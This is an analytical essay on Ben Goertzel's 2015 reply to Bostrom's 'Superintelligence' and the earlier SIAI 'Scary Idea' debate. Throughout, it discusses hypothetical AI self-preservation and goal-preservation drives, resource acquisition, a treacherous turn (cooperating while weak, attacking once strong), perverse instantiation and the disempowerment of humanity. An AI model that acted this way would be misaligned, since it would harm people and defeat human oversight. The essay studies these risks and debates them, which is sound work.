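# Ben Goertzel's 2015 response to Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"

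## From the "Scary Idea" of 2010 to the review of 2015

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher and then director of the university's Future of Humanity Institute, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. The book examines what may happen if people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. A year later Ben Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who was trying to build AGI himself, answered it at length in a review article also titled *Superintelligence*. He agreed with Bostrom that machines far more capable than people are possible and could come this century, but he denied that Bostrom had shown human extinction to be a likely result.

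Bostrom's argument starts with an AI of modest ability that can work on its own design. Each improvement helps it make the next, until it becomes a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. Such a system could take control of the Earth's resources, including people. Being intelligent would not make it care about people (Bostrom's orthogonality thesis), and whatever its goals were, survival and resources would help it achieve them (his instrumental convergence thesis). It would therefore pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, Gregor Betz (2017) reconstructed the argument premise by premise, with the conclusion that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. Much of the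 dispute with Goertzel is about how to interpret that phrase.

Goertzel had worked alongside the people he was criticising. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011), an interview, listed him as chief executive of the AI software company Novamente, leader of OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and adviser to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). SIAI was Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it existed largely because of the dangers Bostrom would write about. In 2008 SIAI and Novamente together gave OpenCog its seed funding, and Goertzel became SIAI's Director of Research, though by his own account he directed only OpenCog research there. SIAI lost interest in the project after a change of leadership, and Goertzel gave up the title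 but stayed on as an adviser.

### The post of October 2010

Goertzel's objections to Bostrom began as objections to SIAI. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, published on 29 October 2010, Goertzel (2010) replied to many commenters on his blog who hoped OpenCog would fail because they believed its success would kill everyone. He named their belief the Scary Idea, the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a design that is provably not dangerous is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". SIAI usually called the safe alternative Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI designed to stay beneficial to humans even after it improves itself.

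Goertzel agreed that AGI, like nanotechnology and biotechnology, could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he could not find an argument that this outcome was "highly likely", although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. So he pieced one together from what people around SIAI had told him, and said what he thought of each premise.

1. *A mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.* He found this reasonably plausible but was not convinced. Enough intelligence might bring with it a sense of connectedness that discourages crushing other sentient beings. He was no surer of that than of its opposite.
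2. *Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human-like values would probably diverge quickly into something with little respect for them.* He doubted it. Human values have changed throughout history and already take many forms, which suggested to him that they are fairly robust.
3. *A hard takeoff is fairly likely.* A hard takeoff is a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence through self-improvement. Goertzel thought it possible and could not put odds on it. He expected none before some system had very obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and he expected the road to that point to be somewhat gradual.
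4. *A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will very probably produce a system with no respect for humans' right to exist.* He had no strong sense of the probability. It would depend on features of the AGI that researchers had yet to identify.

Goertzel allowed that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises. But his answers to the last two premises are largely admissions of ignorance. If nobody can estimate how a takeoff would end, SIAI's confidence was unjustified, but so was any claim that the danger was small.

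Goertzel also doubted that anyone could supply the proof SIAI wanted. A mathematical proof applies to a physical computer only under assumptions about physics, which physicists sometimes revise. No one knows how to define "safety" or "friendliness" as a goal precisely enough to use it in a theorem. He also suspected that any system with high general intelligence and realistic computing resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own design GOLEM, a self-modifying AI meant to keep its original goals, might lead to provable safety, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

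Goertzel proposed experiments instead of proof. Researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their cognition. They would use the results to work towards a theory, and humanity would then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technology. Goertzel saw the objection that someone who accepts the Scary Idea would fear that one of the toddlers will take off. The programme's safety depends on his being right to deny the third premise, because researchers may not have time to learn from weak systems if capability jumps instead of climbing gradually.

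### What LessWrong answered

Readers of LessWrong, a discussion site close to SIAI, took up the post at once in a thread with the same title, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The most useful reply concerned the second premise. One commenter said Goertzel had misunderstood the problem with fragile values, which is that they are hard to implement properly, and that later drift is a side issue. Most AGI programmers, the commenter said, underestimate the difficulty and go for "hacky" solutions. The same commenter noticed that Goertzel had called human value nebulous and ever-shifting as if this were an objection to Yudkowsky's view, when Yudkowsky gives it as a reason for care. The correction seems right, because the survival of human values through centuries of change among humans is little evidence of whether a programmer can get them into a machine.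 Not everyone in the thread agreed that the task was hard, and another commenter complained that Yudkowsky had never shown the core of friendliness to be complex.

On the first premise, a defender of Goertzel's hunch went further than he had and argued that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy, because an AGI without it would forgo endless gains from cooperating with people. Others replied that this borrows an economic argument but omits one of its conditions. Trading with a less efficient partner is better than ignoring that partner, but not better than converting the partner into something more productive, which a superintelligence could do with human beings and their atoms.

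Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written the argument down fared better. One commenter found it odd, because his reconstruction matched what they had been reading on LessWrong for some time. But when others in the thread there asked for a single link to a well-structured statement, they got a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky, in which one reader could not find the argument, and a collection of further links. Goertzel's doubts about proof also drew some sympathy. One commenter thought a complete proof was infeasible but still wanted researchers to work towards one, because their current practice was to publish everything and take no precautions.

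### The dialogue with Muehlhauser

SIAI gave its own answer in 2012, when its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, debated Goertzel in messages exchanged from January to March (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). Goertzel confirmed that the post still reflected his basic opinion and described how such conversations usually went. In 2010 the SIAI researcher Anna Salamon had told a class he was teaching at Rutgers University that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. Asked why, she cited the odds against a random mind being friendly. Goertzel answered that nobody proposed to build a random mind. He planned to give his AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, and to raise it with care. As Goertzel recalled, she then retreated to the weaker claim that the risk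 was not zero.

He asked SIAI to repudiate the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Muehlhauser came close to the last when he stated publicly that the idea was a common view at SIAI and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He promised to write up arguments for whatever he still believed after formalising them.

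One attempt, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012), appeared within weeks as a draft by an SIAI employee whom commenters address as Kaj. It granted that Goertzel had "a valid complaint" about random minds and addressed the kind of AGI he wanted to build, one that was well-meant and carefully raised. Kaj argued that such a system would still very likely turn out unfriendly, because human concepts are complicated and lack satisfactory definitions, and a mind without human inductive biases would mislearn them. Its own concepts would be too opaque for people to check, and it could exploit any gap between its understanding and theirs. This is a better argument than the one about random minds because it starts from Goertzel's plan, but it was only a sketch. A commenter with a background in theoretical computer science found it fuzzy, a set of informal ideas in numbered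 paragraphs.

Muehlhauser pressed hardest on an example that Goertzel had brought up himself. Goertzel's working definition of intelligence was the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, and by that definition a system whose goal was to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse could be highly intelligent. Yet he felt that this goal was stupid, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" could mean here, except that Goertzel did not share the goal. He then asked instead whether a machine with this goal and vast power to achieve it would decide to change the goal, and said he thought it would not.

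Goertzel doubted that such a machine could exist. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a great deal of computation, so a real intelligence would rely partly on implicit processes, which might lead it away from some goals and towards others. He conceded that he had no rigorous argument for this, but said SIAI had none for the opposite view either. Pressed to define a stupid goal, he suggested that it is one a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it were free to interact with the universe and revise its top-level goals through experience. That may be true, but Muehlhauser had asked about a machine that sees no reason to give up its goal, and the definition describes one that already treats its goals as open to revision.

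*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) turned to a paper by Bostrom that already contained the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Goertzel attacked the hedges in their wording, as he would again in 2015. He also doubted that a superintelligence would stick to calculating the decimals of pi. A commenter replied that some people happily spend their lives on pi, though nobody built that goal into them. The exchange ended in May without either man changing his position. Goertzel closed by remarking that on both sides "reason is far weaker than intuition", and he applied this to his own confidence in OpenCog.

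### The same idea in a new book

In the first part of the dialogue, Goertzel had asked for a treatment of the Scary Idea in the style of analytic philosophy, and predicted that anyone who tried to write one would find huge holes. Muehlhauser mentioned that Bostrom had a book coming. When Goertzel reviewed the book, he found the same hole in the argument. He wrote that Bostrom presents the Scary Idea more rigorously and soberly than anyone at SIAI or MIRI had, but with arguments that are no stronger.

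This is a reversal that the review does not mention. In the post of 2010 Goertzel had named Bostrom, with the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, among the well-informed futurists who did *not* accept the Scary Idea. Five years later he summed up a joint Bostrom–Yudkowsky position in six points:

1. Known physics very likely permits superintelligence.
2. Machines that improve themselves are a very likely path to it.
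3. Humans will usually find the course of such a machine very hard to predict.
4. A human-level AGI that starts with human-friendly goals and modifies itself freely will probably, in the end, stop pursuing them.
5. A self-modifying superintelligence will most likely end up with goals that have little in common with human values.
6. Quite likely this would finish the human race, since the machine would care about people as much as builders care about the ants under a construction site.

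Goertzel tended to agree with the first four, agreed partly with the fifth and "not so much" with the sixth. He then reduced the Scary Idea to three steps: many possible minds would be far more powerful than humans and indifferent to them; it is "possible/highly probable" that the AGIs people build, and their descendants, will be like that; and indifferent AGIs will probably do bad things to humans. He called the first step hard to argue with and the third hard to know, because advanced AGIs might go elsewhere. The dispute is over the second step, where he granted "possible" but still saw no argument for "highly probable" except the one from random minds. He answered, as he had in the Rutgers class, that a mind people engineer and teach is not random, and neither are its descendants.

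By 2015 Goertzel also accepted that friendly minds are a small fraction of the possible ones, which he had doubted in 2010. He had earlier denied that value is fragile. He now praised Yudkowsky's argument that it is, but said the argument applied only to AIs with explicit goals to maximise. The three steps leave out proof and hard takeoff, which were both central to the 2010 version. The 2015 version is a weaker claim and is easier to find in Bostrom.

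Bostrom's book only partly supports Goertzel's reading of it as a statement of the Scary Idea. Early in his review, Goertzel says flatly that Bostrom thinks superintelligence is "very likely" to lead to terrible outcomes unless people meet extremely particular conditions. He later admits that Bostrom never says in the book that AGI from ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone. He relies instead on an undertone: one chapter is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", no matching chapter covers utopia, and Bostrom tends to pass quickly over the benefits. Goertzel is right about the emphasis, and "default" is a strong word. When LessWrong commenters argued in 2010 over Yudkowsky's phrase "the default case", one took it to mean what will most probably happen unless somebody acts to prevent it, and another suspected that its vagueness kept critics away. But Bostrom's conclusion,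 as Betz gives it, is that doom is a *plausible* default, which is a stronger claim than that doom is possible and a weaker one than that it is "highly likely". Goertzel's own summary of the chapter, that doom may happen and nobody can rule it out, is much weaker than the Scary Idea he had defined in 2010.

The fourth of his six points misreads Bostrom more plainly, though SIAI did regard keeping an AI's goals stable through self-modification as an unsolved problem. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to protect its goals, as Goertzel himself reports a few pages later, and fears that it will protect the wrong ones. The LessWrong commenter had made nearly the same correction in 2010. Goertzel thus treats a point on which he and Bostrom disagree as common ground. Accepting that point also weakens his own position, because an AGI that drops its first goals may also drop what its teachers gave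 it.

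## Is doom likely, or only possible?

Most of Goertzel's theoretical objections were to the two theses on which Bostrom's argument rests. The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom's book words it, is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal", a final goal being something an agent wants for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means would improve an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" will therefore probably pursue them. Bostrom had already argued for both theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the paper that Goertzel and Muehlhauser had discussed. The means he listed there were survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

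Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky appears to have replied publicly to Goertzel's article. The most direct reply came in 2016 from a LessWrong commenter who found the article very sensible overall but disagreed with most of its main points. Bostrom's 2012 paper and work by people sympathetic to it contain answers to much of the rest.

### What "in principle" leaves open

Goertzel argued that we learn little from knowing that something is possible "in principle". His example was that the laws of thermodynamics allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao. He wanted to know which goals very intelligent minds would have in the actual universe, which the orthogonality thesis does not address.

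Bostrom had said nearly the same in a footnote to his 2012 paper, which explains that the orthogonality thesis is about logical possibility and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence some particular goal. The thesis is meant to show that a machine will not necessarily behave well just because it is very intelligent. Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's who defended the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, wrote that for AI designers it is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Goertzel needs this warning more than he admits, because in 2015 he still thought, as he had in his dialogue with Muehlhauser, that a superintelligence was very unlikely to pursue an extremely stupid goal.

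Armstrong granted that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Setting such cases aside, he argued that anyone who denies the thesis for some other goal must hold that no efficient agent with that goal can exist. They must then also hold that a human society would fail to build one even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive, which is hard to believe for a goal like making paperclips.

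But Armstrong also said that he would not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely "in any dynamical sense", and Goertzel doubted that they do. He suspected that the processes that produce a superintelligence would not leave it with such a goal, even if a determined society could deliberately build one that had it. David Weinbaum, a researcher at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels whose theory Goertzel prefers to Bostrom's, told him that competence and goals "co-evolve and co-determine each other". Armstrong's challenge does not address that claim, though neither Goertzel nor Weinbaum offered much evidence for it.

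Goertzel's other complaint was that "level of intelligence" has no clear meaning. Minds might differ in so many ways that no single ranking makes sense, and some kinds of intelligence might suit some goals and be very bad at others. Bostrom did say what he meant, roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Goertzel's own article also contains an answer, because in it he praises the philosopher David Chalmers for showing that the vagueness of "intelligence" is no objection to predictions of runaway machine progress, so long as some of the key abilities can keep improving. The vagueness is no objection to the danger either, since the danger requires only an AI that is much better than people at achieving its goals. Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for AI risk relies on an ambiguity between instrumental and general intelligence, but Häggström (2021) concluded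 in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the case survives this objection.

### How broad is a "broad spectrum"?

Goertzel asked what share of agents Bostrom's "broad spectrum" covers. It could be 90 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and he thought nobody knew enough to give even a rough figure. He is right that the phrase doesn't specify a share. Bostrom's 2012 wording, "many intelligent agents", is no more precise.

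Goertzel also suspected that Bostrom's list of goals projected the values of evolved animals onto superintelligences, much as a dog asked to predict the goals of future super-dogs might say meat, sex and running around in fields. Evolved animals live in separate bodies and sometimes struggle for resources, but superintelligences might fuse into a network and have abundant resources, so their motives could be quite different.

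Bostrom, however, derives these tendencies from what helps an agent achieve its goals, not from how animals behave. Suppose an agent has a goal that extends into the future. If the agent is still around later, it can act to bring the goal about, so it has a reason to stay around even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to keep its goal, because a later self with other goals would not work toward the present one. Bostrom disliked the word "drive", which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro used for these tendencies, because it suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns, for example, without having a drive to. Abundance doesn't remove the reason to acquire more resources, either. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check that it had made them properly, if it gave up nothing it cared about by doing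 so.

*AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of Omohundro's argument, raises the opposite difficulty from Goertzel's, that the theory's agents are too unlike human beings. Many people do not want to improve themselves in the relevant sense. They reject high-powered careers, or give up some mental ability for other pleasures. The theory must therefore assume either that superintelligent AIs would have different motives from a large part of humanity, or that ordinary people would acquire the drives if they became superintelligent. The theory does presuppose an agent with lasting final goals, but the dog comparison gives no reason to think a superintelligence would lack them.

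In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019), who is sympathetic to the theory, conceded that both theses can be criticised on their validity and scope. He tested them against contradictions that arise when goals refer to themselves, against moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts), and against the messiness of human motivation. He also considered the physicist Max Tegmark's challenge that goals can stop making sense as an agent learns more about the world. An AI built to maximise the number of souls in heaven, for example, might discover that heaven does not exist. Häggström judged the criticisms "far from conclusive" but thought they warranted some humility about predictions. He still considered the theory the only available framework for predicting what an advanced AI would want.

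### The competition argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, had argued that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. (A utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them.) He also argued, as Goertzel reports, that systems which try to preserve themselves are more likely to survive. Goertzel used the same appeal to survival to reach the opposite conclusion:

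1. Suppose that powerful AGIs compete, and that each can design its own successor.
2. System A is willing to build any successor it can think of. System B will build only successors that continue B's identity.
3. A has more freedom in design, so it will probably produce the stronger competitor.
4. A system that insists on keeping the same utility function through every modification has the same handicap as B.
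5. Victory therefore goes to systems that do not care about preserving themselves or their goals, and simply create the most powerful successors they can.

The LessWrong commenter answered that such a contest is a form of evolutionary pressure, which is why people expected the drives in the first place. A system like A may well build a stronger successor, but that only starts the contest. An AGI will soon edit itself out of existence unless it values its own continuity.

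Goertzel could reply that A's line of successors wins even though A disappears. But the line keeps winning only if each successor also tries to build something more powerful, since a successor that lost interest would stop competing. The winners would then share a lasting aim, which is power, and building the most powerful possible successor also takes resources. So the argument may remove self-preservation and loyalty to an original goal from Bostrom's list, but it leaves resource acquisition, the item that most threatens people.

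Bostrom had already granted some of this. He thought software agents able to copy themselves and swap memories might not care about surviving as particular individuals. He described cases where an agent has reason to change its own final goals, for instance to make its promises believable. He also warned that other superintelligences would complicate the convergent reasons in ways nobody fully understands.

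Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) analyze the competitive case in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. In their example, AGIs meet in random pairs every day and play a game in which each can win the other's cooperation only by showing that it values cooperating. Let p be the share of an AGI's utility function that it devotes to influencing others, which leaves 1 − p for everything else it wants. A higher p brings the AGI more resources. If many AGIs are struggling to survive and cannot agree to limit the competition, p approaches one.

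The AGIs in this example give up almost all their original goals, as Goertzel expected. But their new utility functions are suited to survival, which is one of the values he called a projection from biology. The result also depends on there being rivals of similar strength. An AGI far more powerful than everything around it, the case Bostrom worries about most, would probably keep its goals because it has no rivals it needs to influence. Miller and colleagues stated that their analysis does not weaken the arguments about risk.

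Goertzel then added that he did not think simple competition between powerful AGIs was very likely, and gave this as a reason for being unimpressed by Omohundro. This is an equally good reason to set aside Goertzel's own argument, which depends on such competition, unlike Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to keep its goals.

### Minds that people build

Goertzel gave more weight to his old point that a mind people build and teach is not a random one, and in 2015 he used it against both of Bostrom's theses. The AGIs that actually appear may belong to a quite different "broad spectrum" within the larger spectrum of possible minds, so what most possible minds would do matters little.

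This is a good objection to any argument that infers what engineers will produce by counting possible minds. It also bears on Gallow's later paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, which uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis and considers agents whose desires are selected at random. Goertzel would say that the behaviour of such agents tells us little about the ones people will make.

The LessWrong commenter replied that nobody knows where a given design path leads, so nobody can guarantee that following it differs from making a random mind. This is a fair answer to someone who promises safety, but it does not show that disaster is likely, because not knowing the outcome does not make every outcome equally probable. Builders who aim for human-friendly values will presumably get closer to them than chance would.

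Armstrong expected the first AI developers to aim at a narrow target in the space of goals, but they might still miss it. He observed that programmers sometimes install exactly the goals they specified and only later realise that they wanted something else. In the same passage where he relied on AGIs' upbringing, Goertzel wrote that experience would probably take them in directions "very different from anything we currently expect". If their development is that unpredictable, a human starting point is weaker evidence about where they will end up.

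Bostrom also had an argument that does not involve random minds, although Goertzel's article gives it little attention. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom says it would be easier to engineer an AI that wants to count grains of sand or calculate pi than one with human-like values. Thorstad sets out a later version of the case in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, then discusses ways to resist it. This version has a similar premise, that aligned AI systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that are "still superficially attractive to deploy". It holds that some of the misaligned systems will seek power and eventually disempower humanity. Goertzel's point about random minds does not answer this version. To resist it, he has to show that giving an AI good values is easier than it looks, which he later tried to do with his Value Learning Thesis.

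### Reward, goals and open-ended intelligence

An AI might also achieve its goal literally but with ruinous results, which Bostrom calls *perverse instantiation*. For example, an AI whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins. If its makers forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it puts electrodes into people's pleasure centres.

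Goertzel agreed that the examples refute "certain simplistic approaches" to building and instructing an AGI, but denied that they reveal a problem with machine intelligence in general. He thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky saw every AI as a reward-maximiser, and that another kind of AI might absorb complex human values by interacting with people, without anyone having to write them down. He acknowledged that such an AI might still learn the wrong lessons, or take a treacherous turn, cooperating while it was weak and attacking once it was strong.

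The label is not quite accurate. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper from Yudkowsky's institute, says explicitly that it is not about today's reward-maximising learners but about future systems whose utility functions assign value to states of the world. Goertzel's complaint still applies, since he objected to explicit utility functions too. But the danger does not depend on a machine having one. Armstrong argued for orthogonality without assuming a separate utility function, which neural networks and human beings lack. He counted an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so a machine that ends up making ice cream whatever happens has ice cream among its goals. A machine can learn goals of this kind, including wrong ones.

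Goertzel also admitted that his own system, OpenCog, is an awkward example. He wrote that it is "far more goal-driven than any human being", with formal goals built into its design. He argued that these goals guide the system without fully controlling it. Other processes inside it can help to redefine them, and the original goals may serve only to get a more open kind of intelligence started. Meanwhile, they still guide the system, so its builders have to worry about how it will interpret them.

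Goertzel took his idea of that more open intelligence from Weinbaum and Veitas's *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015). They start from the usual definition of intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, which is much like Goertzel's own working definition. They argue that this definition assumes a finished agent with a clear boundary and given goals, and so leaves out the process that produced the agent and determined which problems it would care about. In this process, which they call open-ended intelligence, many different interacting parts become better coordinated and form new wholes, as in evolution, a developing brain or a beehive.

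Their proposed measure uses two quantities, integration and operational complexity. They define the integration of a population P as the sum of the parts' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole, I(P) = ΣH(pᵢ) − H(P). It is zero when the parts behave independently and grows as they become more dependent on one another. Operational complexity reflects how many distinct behaviours the whole can show. Intelligence requires a balance of the two, because independent parts don't form a system and a system whose parts all do the same thing has little variety. They do not say how to combine the two quantities, and they list better measurement among the open problems.

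Goertzel thinks the theory describes people better than utility functions do. Human goals shift constantly, and growing up involves more than getting better at satisfying the wishes one had at age five. He argues that an AGI that must always maximise its original goals cannot develop this way because, whatever it discovers, it cannot recognise that those goals came from a limited understanding of the world.

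The LessWrong commenter doubted that anyone could drop optimisation and keep preferences, except by defining "optimisation" very narrowly. The commenter also answered the objection that a child who preserved every value would never become an adult, arguing that growing up is itself a kind of preservation and that the alternative is growing into a tumour. If human values are fragile, most changes to them make them worse. Biology already keeps human development mostly on course, which makes staying on course look easy, but nobody has done the equivalent work for machines.

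Weinbaum and Veitas give some support to this reply. In their account, values emerge during development, but those that settle become part of an individual's identity and resist change. A stable agent would then protect its values much as Bostrom expects. They also describe how a mutated cell can become a cancer cell "as stable as" a healthy one and go on to damage the whole organism. They acknowledge that what open-ended intelligence finally produces seems inherently unpredictable, so it is hard to direct to a useful purpose.

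### From "not shown" to "unlikely"

Goertzel found an undertone of doom in passages such as Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, in which nobody notices anything unusual until "the game is already lost". Bostrom assumes here that the resulting AGI is hostile, and leaves out the chance that it might help people or go away. The orthogonality and convergence theses do not support that assumption. Orthogonality is about which agents could exist, and convergence is about what many of them would do, but neither gives the probability that people will build a dangerous one.

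As in 2010, it does not follow that the probability of doom is low. Goertzel mostly acknowledged this, calling his optimism an intuition he could not prove. But he also put the odds of AGI killing everyone at "not that high", and that estimate has no better support than Bostrom's.

The LessWrong commenter thought that Bostrom's and Goertzel's positions were about equally strong and that choosing between them seemed almost a matter of temperament. In Bostrom's view, safety depends on following principles that nobody has found yet. As the commenter understood him, Goertzel answers that people might follow those principles by accident as easily as they might break them. This comparison is too generous to Goertzel, who had accepted that friendly minds are a small fraction of possible minds. If they are rare, people are unlikely to create one by accident, so his optimism depends on how well design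 and teaching can steer AI toward friendliness.

Goertzel's picture of successors without fixed goals does not help his case. He asked why a universe full of them should be hostile to people who wanted to remain human, but they could harm people without being hostile. Bostrom pointed out that humans are physical resources as well as possible threats, and a system trying only to build a stronger successor can use resources as readily as one trying to make paperclips. A fixed goal at least gives designers something to try to get right. Without one, good values would have to survive every redesign, in a competition that Goertzel thought would favour systems that do not try to preserve anything. The commenter's nightmare was an AGI that improves itself in whichever direction is fastest and then gets stuck somewhere unpleasant for humans.

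## Who should build it, and how fast?

People have to decide who may build AGI, and how fast, without knowing how likely a disaster is. As Goertzel understood him, Bostrom wanted slower development under tight control. Goertzel wanted to proceed with open development because he thought pursuing AGI now was more likely to do good than harm.

### A small group of the right people

Goertzel used the name *Friendly AI vanguardism* for the view that safe superintelligence is so hard to build that the world can trust only a small group of exceptionally intelligent and rational people with the right goals to try. He had encountered this view at SIAI, whose early plan, as far as he could tell, was to gather brilliant people to build a Friendly AI in secret and save the world. He thought SIAI had matured a great deal since, but he found a subtler form of the same attitude in Bostrom's book.

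Goertzel quoted three passages from Bostrom. In one, Bostrom suggests that work on the control problem (how to keep a superintelligence from doing harm) may depend on "extreme levels of intellectual performance" even more than building the machine does, and that trial and error can contribute little to it. In another, he writes that an international project to develop safe superintelligence would have to be "an extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise", perhaps with its scientists physically isolated and able to communicate with the outside world only through one vetted channel. In the third, he says that all of humanity could sponsor, for example through the UN General Assembly, a project that employed "only a single scientist".

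Goertzel first wrote that Bostrom "almost" recommends a small vanguard, and soon afterwards that he is "advocating" control of AGI research by the UN and the world's governments. Bostrom does not go that far. He describes the security such a project would need, and adds that it "might be nearly unattainable at present". Bostrom's example of a single scientist illustrates the difference between how many people do the work and how many have a say in its aims. According to *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, Bostrom suggested a much milder step that people could take straight away, which was to promote a "common good principle" that superintelligence should serve all of humanity and widely shared ethical ideals.

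Still, Goertzel had reason to worry. Bostrom favoured collaboration mainly because it could prevent a race in which every team neglects safety to win. Anyone who wants a joint project for that reason, and agrees that it needs this much security, has accepted a closed project.

Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer on technology, told Goertzel that restricting AGI to a chosen few was "the highway to tyranny", because whoever had guns and money would control the few. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, had already listed ways an elite project can go wrong. Someone may subvert its leaders, outsiders may take it by force, or a member may defect for power or reward. The isolation and lie detectors that Bostrom discusses would help against defectors, but not against a government that decides to keep the results for itself.

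Secrecy also does more harm if safety has to be learned by experiment, because it keeps outsiders from contributing. Goertzel had wanted since 2010 to learn about the ethics of AGIs from early systems, and Bostrom has moved closer to that view. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects safety research to go fastest just after an AGI-capable system exists, when researchers can probe the real system and use it to help them. He calls this a "safety windfall". However, he does not say that the public should do the probing, and a company could get the same benefit while working in secret.

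### Open source and many AGIs

Goertzel's alternative was open-source development, which he was already pursuing with OpenCog. Anyone can read and use OpenCog's code, and he hoped this would let the whole world contribute technical and moral insight. Goertzel and Pitt cited the programmers' maxim "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and argued that closed projects rarely get as much criticism as open ones.

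A commenter on *Superintelligence 28* suggested a compromise in which one core team writes the software and outside teams examine it for flaws. The commenter believed that a company writing software for the space shuttle had worked similarly. This would provide much of the scrutiny Goertzel wanted without giving everyone a copy of the system.

Goertzel conceded that a terrorist group or a dictator could take public AGI code, develop it privately and build killer robots or a hostile superintelligence. In 2012 he and Pitt answered that instructions for many dangerous technologies are already public, yet terrorists make little use of them. They argued that people who join such groups usually can't turn published research into working machines, but admitted that they could not estimate how much protection this gives. By 2015 Goertzel had a "strong suspicion" that the international technical community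 would move much faster than such groups and reach AGI first.

The shortage of skill is a real protection only until the code works, because a working AGI can supply the skill itself. Goertzel also undermines the argument elsewhere in his article by warning that, as technology advances, fewer people with less specialised knowledge can do more damage.

Goertzel expected open development to produce many AGIs in different places that would balance one another and have to coordinate. He thought this would prevent disasters better than a single project would, but called that only a guess. Bostrom was wary of this outcome. *Superintelligence 27*, the same group's guide to an earlier part of the book, reports Bostrom's view that cheap hardware gives small projects a better chance and that such projects are less likely to care about safety. Goertzel also thought the many AGIs might fuse into one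 larger mind and so no longer balance one another.

### Protection and the AGI Nanny

Goertzel accused Bostrom of neglecting how AGI could protect people from other dangers. Synthetic biology was advancing in public view, and he would not have been very surprised if an obscure laboratory had produced an unusually robust pathogen within a year. Governments collected more surveillance data than they could examine. He thought the odds were "pretty high" that AGI would save people from terrorists with advanced weapons. Stopping only AGI would therefore remove a defence against these dangers along with the threat from AGI itself.

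Kenzi Amodei, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 27*, gave an independent reason to take the other dangers more seriously. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no civilisation that has spread among them, so some step towards such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, it is probably not a runaway AI, because an AI that took over its planet and expanded into space would be as visible as a civilisation that did the same. Other risks, including unknown ones, should then count for more. A commenter objected that an AI could destroy a civilisation without colonising anything.

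Even if Goertzel is right about the dangers of other technologies, AGI protects people from them only if it is safe itself and helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it unwise to assume that defences against those technologies would keep ahead of attacks, and it is equally unwise to assume this about an AGI that anyone can copy.

His most ambitious proposal for protection was the AGI Nanny, an AGI that would temporarily guard humanity against its own dangerous technology while more advanced AGIs emerged at a measured pace. He admitted that the case for it was not conclusive, but thought it had fewer and less serious gaps than Bostrom's main arguments.

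The Nanny is in tension with Goertzel's dislike of central control. He had just rejected a halt to all dangerous technology because it would require a global police state, which he considered ethically questionable and unlikely to work. Yet he granted that the Nanny would also be a police state, in a sense. He expected it to differ from past police states because it would combine policing with compassionate ethics, an end to material scarcity and a rational pursuit of a good future.

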